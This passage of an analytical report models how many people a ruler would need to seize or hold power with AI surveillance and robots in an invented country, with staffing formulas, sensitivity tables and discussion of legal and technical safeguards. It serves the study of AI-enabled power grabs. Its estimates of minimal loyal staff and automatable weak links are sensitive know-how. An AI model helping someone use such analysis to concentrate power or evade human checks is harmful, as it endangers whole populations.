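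Even if the Senate's text became law, it would do little to raise the number of people needed for command, because one person can satisfy its requirement of "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. Manual control can also undermine the proposal that machines refuse unlawful orders, because a commander whose robots refused could operate them manually. Requiring several independent people to authorise an override would reduce this conflict.

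The Pentagon is bringing its scattered drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan for a single headquarters under a four-star officer, to begin operating by October 2027. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. The headquarters may do more to develop drones and train units than to direct them in battle. The Senate committee's version would use its forces through other commands, which would keep some of the division that Forethought wants. But a single headquarters could make it easier for one person to control many machines if a later government changed its role.

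### Removing the rules

A leader determined to seize power can change the rules, most easily the policies he controls himself. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and remove unnecessary barriers to deploying AI. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor quoted by Small Wars Journal, warns that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise such directives without asking Congress. He thinks a law would be better, but that it might preserve only the appearance of human control if there were no ways to hold people accountable.

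Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards on the way to taking power, but argues that he could not remove all of them alone. For example, if an AI company uses technical means to enforce the terms on which the government uses its models, he needs the company's help to change them. Some leaders might also never consider a coup unless they saw an easy opportunity.

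This reply is convincing for a country whose legislature, courts and companies can still refuse a leader's demands. A president who needs a company's engineers to remove a restriction, and a court's permission to make them do it, has to involve people who might expose him. The rules therefore raise the number of people he needs, even if the rules could not survive an open attack. They offer much less protection once he has taken power and can replace the judges and executives. In an established autocracy, a rule requiring three signatures adds two people only while the ruler chooses to keep it.

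## How the total changes with each assumption

A simple model can add up the people needed to review alerts and to direct and repair machines in the invented country of 50 million. Its inputs are round numbers chosen to show how strongly the total depends on each assumption, not to predict what any real state would need.

The model assumes that everyone works 1,700 hours a year. This is close to the 2023 average of 1,683 hours in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to Muhamad (2024), in *Mexico, an OECD Country with the Longest Working Hours*. It has three formulas:

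- Review staff = alerts per year × hours per alert ÷ 1,700
- Operators = machines × 5 ÷ machines per operator
- Maintainers = machines × yearly hours of upkeep per machine ÷ 1,700

The 5 is the number of employees needed to staff one post day and night. Suppose the country has 1 million alerts a year that take two hours each to review, and 100,000 machines that each need 100 hours of upkeep a year. If each operator on duty runs 100 machines, the country needs about 1,180 reviewers, 5,000 operators and 5,880 maintainers. The total is about 12,060 people, or one for every 4,150 inhabitants.

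The table shows how the total changes when these inputs are ten times worse. Numbers are rounded to the nearest ten, so some rows do not add up exactly.

| Change | Reviewers | Operators | Maintainers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,180 | 5,000 | 5,880 | 12,060 |
| 10 million alerts | 11,760 | 5,000 | 5,880 | 22,650 |
| 10 machines per operator | 1,180 | 50,000 | 5,880 | 57,060 |
| 1,000 hours of upkeep | 1,180 | 5,000 | 58,820 | 65,000 |
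| All three | 11,760 | 50,000 | 58,820 | 120,590 |
| 1 million machines | 1,180 | 50,000 | 58,820 | 110,000 |
| All four | 11,760 | 500,000 | 588,240 | 1,100,000 |

The number of machines affects the total most because it changes how many operators and maintainers are needed. It is also the least technical assumption, since it depends on how much unrest the ruler expects and whether he means to deter or suppress it.

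Errors in the assumptions can raise the total much more than they can lower it. If each operator could supervise 1,000 machines instead of 100, the ruler would need 4,500 fewer people, but if each could supervise only 10, he would need 45,000 more.

### When several assumptions are wrong

The usual way to test a model, changing one input at a time, can be misleading. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) shows that with ten inputs, this method leaves more than 99.75 percent of the range of possibilities unexplored. It also misses the joint effects of inputs, a failure that *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) calls the crucial limitation of all such methods.

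In this model, the first three inputs each affect a different group of workers, so their increases can be added together. The number of machines, however, multiplies two of the groups. Adding the four separate increases to the starting total gives about 218,500 people, but making all four changes together gives 1.1 million.

A fuller test lets each of the four inputs be ten times better, unchanged or ten times worse. The 81 combinations give totals from about 230 people to 1.1 million. The median is 22,650, nearly twice the starting total of 12,060. Without the eight lowest and eight highest results, the range is still 2,260 to 593,000. The combinations are not equally likely, so the range isn't a forecast, but it shows how little any single figure means. Saltelli and colleagues note that an honest analysis can produce an inconveniently wide range, which may tempt modellers to adjust their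 inputs until the result looks more useful.

The inputs are also likely to worsen together. An uprising would produce more alerts, more requests for help from operators and more broken machines, and it might force the ruler to deploy more machines. Suppose each of the first three inputs has a 10 percent chance of being ten times worse. The chance that all three are ten times worse is one in 1,000 if they are independent and one in ten if they share a single cause. The average total is about 22,900 people in both cases. If the inputs are independent, a ruler who planned for the average would be far short of staff 19 percent of the time, because that is how often operators or upkeep would turn out ten times worse. With a shared cause, he would be short only 10 percent of the time, but he would then always need about 120,600 people. If the number of machines can also be ten times higher, a shared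 cause raises the average from about 41,500 people to 120,900.

### How bad the inputs could be

Multiplying every input by ten treats them as equally uncertain, but the number of alerts could easily be far more than ten times higher. At the 99 percent accuracy that Anastasopoulos and Lian use as an example, a single scan of the invented country would wrongly flag about 500,000 people, so two scans a year would account for the million alerts. Daily scans would require about 215,000 reviewers if every alert took two hours, but only 600 if each took 20 seconds, as in the reports about Lavender. How carefully the ruler wants each alert checked can therefore matter more than the number of alerts.

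The estimate of 5,000 operators would rise to 11,600 at Waymo's ratio of 43 cars per assistant on duty, which is the best measured figure. It would rise to 500,000 if each machine needed its own pilot, as many military drones do. The range is hard to narrow because companies don't disclose how often their staff intervene.

The number of maintainers has the widest range. If the robots needed as much upkeep as large military drones, they would require 7.7 million maintainers. How often the robots break therefore affects the total more than how well they make decisions.

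### Adding suppliers and commanders

The 12,060 people exclude those who supply the machines and those who command the apparatus. If each manager supervises ten people, 5,000 operators need 555 managers. Suppose the command group adds another 45 people, of whom 20 make decisions at the top and 25 are engineers who can change the software on every machine. Suppose also that the apparatus has its own power stations, data centres and factories, and that these and their supply chains employ 9,200 people. The total is then about 21,860.

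The figure for suppliers depends on which workers are counted. The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts energy employment worldwide at 76 million in 2024, or about 2 percent of all workers. The share is above 4 percent in Canada, South Korea and the Middle East. If the invented country has 25 million workers, 2 percent would be 500,000 people. Balkan Green Energy News' *IEA, Employment in the energy sector is growing twice as fast* gives 22.6 million for electricity alone, or about 140,000 people in the invented country at the world average. A ruler who relies on the public grid needs many of these people, although hardly any of their work is for him.

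AI has not yet done much to reduce this number. More than half of energy workers have applied technical jobs, such as electrician or pipefitter, compared with a quarter of all workers. The IEA finds that current uses of AI do not significantly reduce the need for such workers in construction, operations and maintenance.

### From needed staff to loyal staff

Multiplying the size of each group by the assumed share that must be loyal gives the number of people whose willingness the ruler depends on. The table compares a country where workers refuse one by one with one where they refuse together.

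| Group | People needed | Loyal share if people refuse singly | Loyal staff | Loyal share if people refuse together | Loyal staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 1,180 | 1% | 12 | 50% | 590 |
| Operators and their managers | 5,555 | 1% | 56 | 50% | 2,778 |
| Maintainers | 5,880 | 1% | 59 | 50% | 2,940 |
| Suppliers | 9,200 | 0% | 0 | 20% | 1,840 |
| Command group | 45 | 100% | 45 | 100% | 45 |
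| Total | 21,860 | | 172 | | 8,193 |

Both cases have the same apparatus and number of employees, but the second requires 48 times as many loyal people, partly because the two shares are so far apart. A smaller change, from 1 to 10 percent in the share of reviewers, operators and maintainers who must be loyal, would raise the loyal staff from 172 to about 1,310, nearly eight times as many. That is slightly more than the effect of having ten times as many machines, and about twice the effect of a tenfold worse operator ratio.

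Nobody has measured these shares. They also depend on things an engineer can't test, such as whether the mechanics have a union or whether the operators know anyone in the crowd. A strike could move the country from the first case to the second in a day.

### A week or ten years

To seize power, a ruler might need only 20,000 of the machines for a week, provided the rest of the armed forces stood aside. At 100 machines per operator and two 12-hour shifts a day, that takes 400 operators, or 445 people with the command group of 45. They could ignore most repairs and use fuel and parts already in stock. Holding the country for years takes the full staff of 21,860, 49 times as many.

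The Afghan air force shows how quickly a force can weaken without its maintainers. An audit by SIGAR, the American inspector general for Afghanistan's reconstruction, found that contractors did most of the maintenance on most of the air force's aircraft. The United States provided more than $700 million for this support in the 2020 fiscal year. Janes (2021) reports that in March 2021 the inspector general, John Sopko, quoted military advisers who thought no Afghan aircraft could stay combat-effective for more than a few months without foreign contractors.

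The contractors left that summer. The share of the Afghan air force's Black Hawk helicopters that were ready to fly fell from 77 percent in April and May to 39 percent in June, according to *After US Withdrawal, Can Afghan Air Force Keep Planes Flying?* (2021). For its AC-208 light attack planes, the share fell from 93 to 63 percent. The air force was also flying its aircraft too hard as the Taliban advanced, so the loss of contractors doesn't explain the whole decline. A ruler who lost his mechanics during an uprising would face the same combination of heavier flying and less maintenance.

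Over ten years, the ruler would also have to replace people who leave. If 5 percent of the 21,860 staff left each year, he would have to recruit and train about 10,900 replacements. Some of these posts would be hard to fill. In rich countries, the IEA counts 2.4 energy workers close to retirement for every one under 25.

### Which assumptions matter most

The table ranks the assumptions by how much each one changes the result. The ranges differ in width, so the exact order matters less than the gap between the top and the bottom.

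| Assumption | Values compared | Result | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long control must last | A week with 20,000 machines, or years with 100,000 | 445 or 21,860 needed staff | 49 times |
| Who must be loyal | People refuse singly or together | 172 or 8,193 loyal staff | 48 times |
| Which suppliers count | The apparatus's own suppliers, or the whole energy industry | 21,860 or 512,700 needed staff | 23 times |
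| Number of machines | 100,000 or 1 million | 12,060 or 110,000 | 9 times |
| Upkeep per machine | 100 or 1,000 hours a year | 12,060 or 65,000 | 5 times |
| Machines per operator | 100 or 10 | 12,060 or 57,060 | 5 times |
| Alerts | 1 million or 10 million | 12,060 or 22,650 | 2 times |

The three assumptions at the top are about politics or about what to count, so two people who agree completely about the technology could give estimates that differ by a factor of 20 or more. Working hours have little effect on the total. If everyone worked 2,207 hours a year, as the average Mexican worker does, the starting total would fall only to about 9,400.

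### The least automated task sets the minimum

The total can't fall below the number of people required for the indispensable task that machines do worst, however good machines are at the other tasks. Economists call such tasks weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model an economy in which every task is essential and more of one can only partly make up for less of another, so total output can never exceed the output of the weakest task.

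One version of their formula, for two tasks with outputs *a* and *b*, is 1 ÷ (1/*a* + 1/*b*). If surveillance has an output of 100 and repair an output of 10, the total is 9.1. Increasing surveillance tenfold raises the total only to 9.9, and no amount of surveillance can raise it above 10. Doubling repair instead raises it to 16.7.

History gives this view some support. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses would have lost 87 percent of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if no tasks had been automated after 1950, even if existing machines had kept improving. They used ChatGPT to identify which tasks had been automated and when, so the exact percentage is uncertain. The estimate suggests that the ruler could reduce staff more by automating a new kind of repair than by improving software that already works well.

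If software replaced every reviewer and operator in the invented country, the 5,880 maintainers would remain. If robots then took over 95 percent of the maintenance, the rest would still occupy 294 people. The real minimum could be higher, because faults happen in particular places. Keeping one mechanic on duty in each of 200 towns takes 1,000 employees, most of whom would usually have nothing to repair.

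*O-Ring Automation*, a 2026 paper by the economists Gans and Goldfarb, explains why subtracting jobs one task at a time can be misleading. In their model, the quality of the final output depends on the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together. If surveillance, direction and repair each work 95 percent of the time, all three work together 86 percent of the time. If repair falls to 50 percent, the total falls to 45 percent, and even perfect surveillance and direction could only raise it to 50. Workers freed from one task can also spend more time on those that remain. A ruler whose robots took over routine repairs might therefore keep all his mechanics so that they could do the difficult repairs better.

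*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) proves that some essential physical work can need people forever if replacing all of them would take more computing power than will ever be available. But the proof assumes an economy that grows without limit. A ruler who only wants to keep 100,000 machines working needs a fixed amount of repair, so a shortage of computing power is much less likely to stop him from automating it. His minimum staff may therefore be needed only until robots can do the last repairs.

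Cutting staff close to the minimum could even increase the number of people the ruler has to trust. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that damage to one weak link can do great harm. Among 5,880 replaceable mechanics, the ruler might depend on the loyalty of 59. If he had only 294, could not replace them, and needed half of them to stay, he would depend on 147.

### What the model leaves out

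The model's inputs are fixed, but the number of alerts and the time each takes would keep changing as people learned to avoid detection. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect this to force the state to retrain its surveillance models continually. They add that companies may exaggerate how reliable their products are, so a ruler could also start with the wrong inputs.

People's fear of surveillance can also reduce the number of staff a ruler needs. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a "panopticon bluff", in which people censor themselves because they think the state sees more than it does. While the bluff works, the ruler can control the country with fewer machines than the model assumes. If a public failure exposes the bluff, he may suddenly need many more machines.

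The size of the staff could also affect how the ruler behaves. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that the threat of unrest makes governments respond to what people want, and that advanced AI might let a state predict and stop unrest before it has any effect. A ruler with such a system could treat people worse with less risk of unrest. If the system then failed, he would have only the small staff he had kept to control a population angrier than before.

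Most importantly, the model cannot show whether 100,000 machines would be enough. Iran had AI-driven street cameras before the uprising of January 2026, but they did not stop millions of people from protesting in all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the regime's survival to extreme violence by forces that included foreign militias, with a death toll that may have exceeded 30,000. A model that counted only the staff for Iran's cameras would have left out these forces.

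### Comparison with the published figures

The forum estimate of 1 in 200 Americans fit for military service came to about 539,000 workers, 45 times the starting total of 12,060. However, the forum estimate is mainly of the people needed to build robots, while the model's total is of the people needed to use them. The model gives a similar total, about 560,000, if the country has 1 million machines and each operator can supervise only 10.

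The starting total is about a fifteenth of the 184,000 police and watchmen the country would have at British India's proportions. If alerts, operators and upkeep are all ten times worse, the total rises to 120,600, so a ruler with poor machines might save no staff compared with the 106,000 police the country would have at China's estimated national rate in 2017.

The 445 people needed for a week are fewer than the roughly two thousand soldiers in a few battalions, which have been enough for some past coups. In both cases, success depends on other forces not intervening.

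At the low end, making all four inputs ten times better still leaves about 230 people, not counting suppliers or commanders. That is far above the threshold of 25 in nonplus's estimate, which counts rulers but not their staff. The model can reach Forethought's single person only if every other group is empty, including the mechanics who handle the last unusual repairs. Forethought assumes robots that can fully replace human workers, which would make those groups empty from the start.
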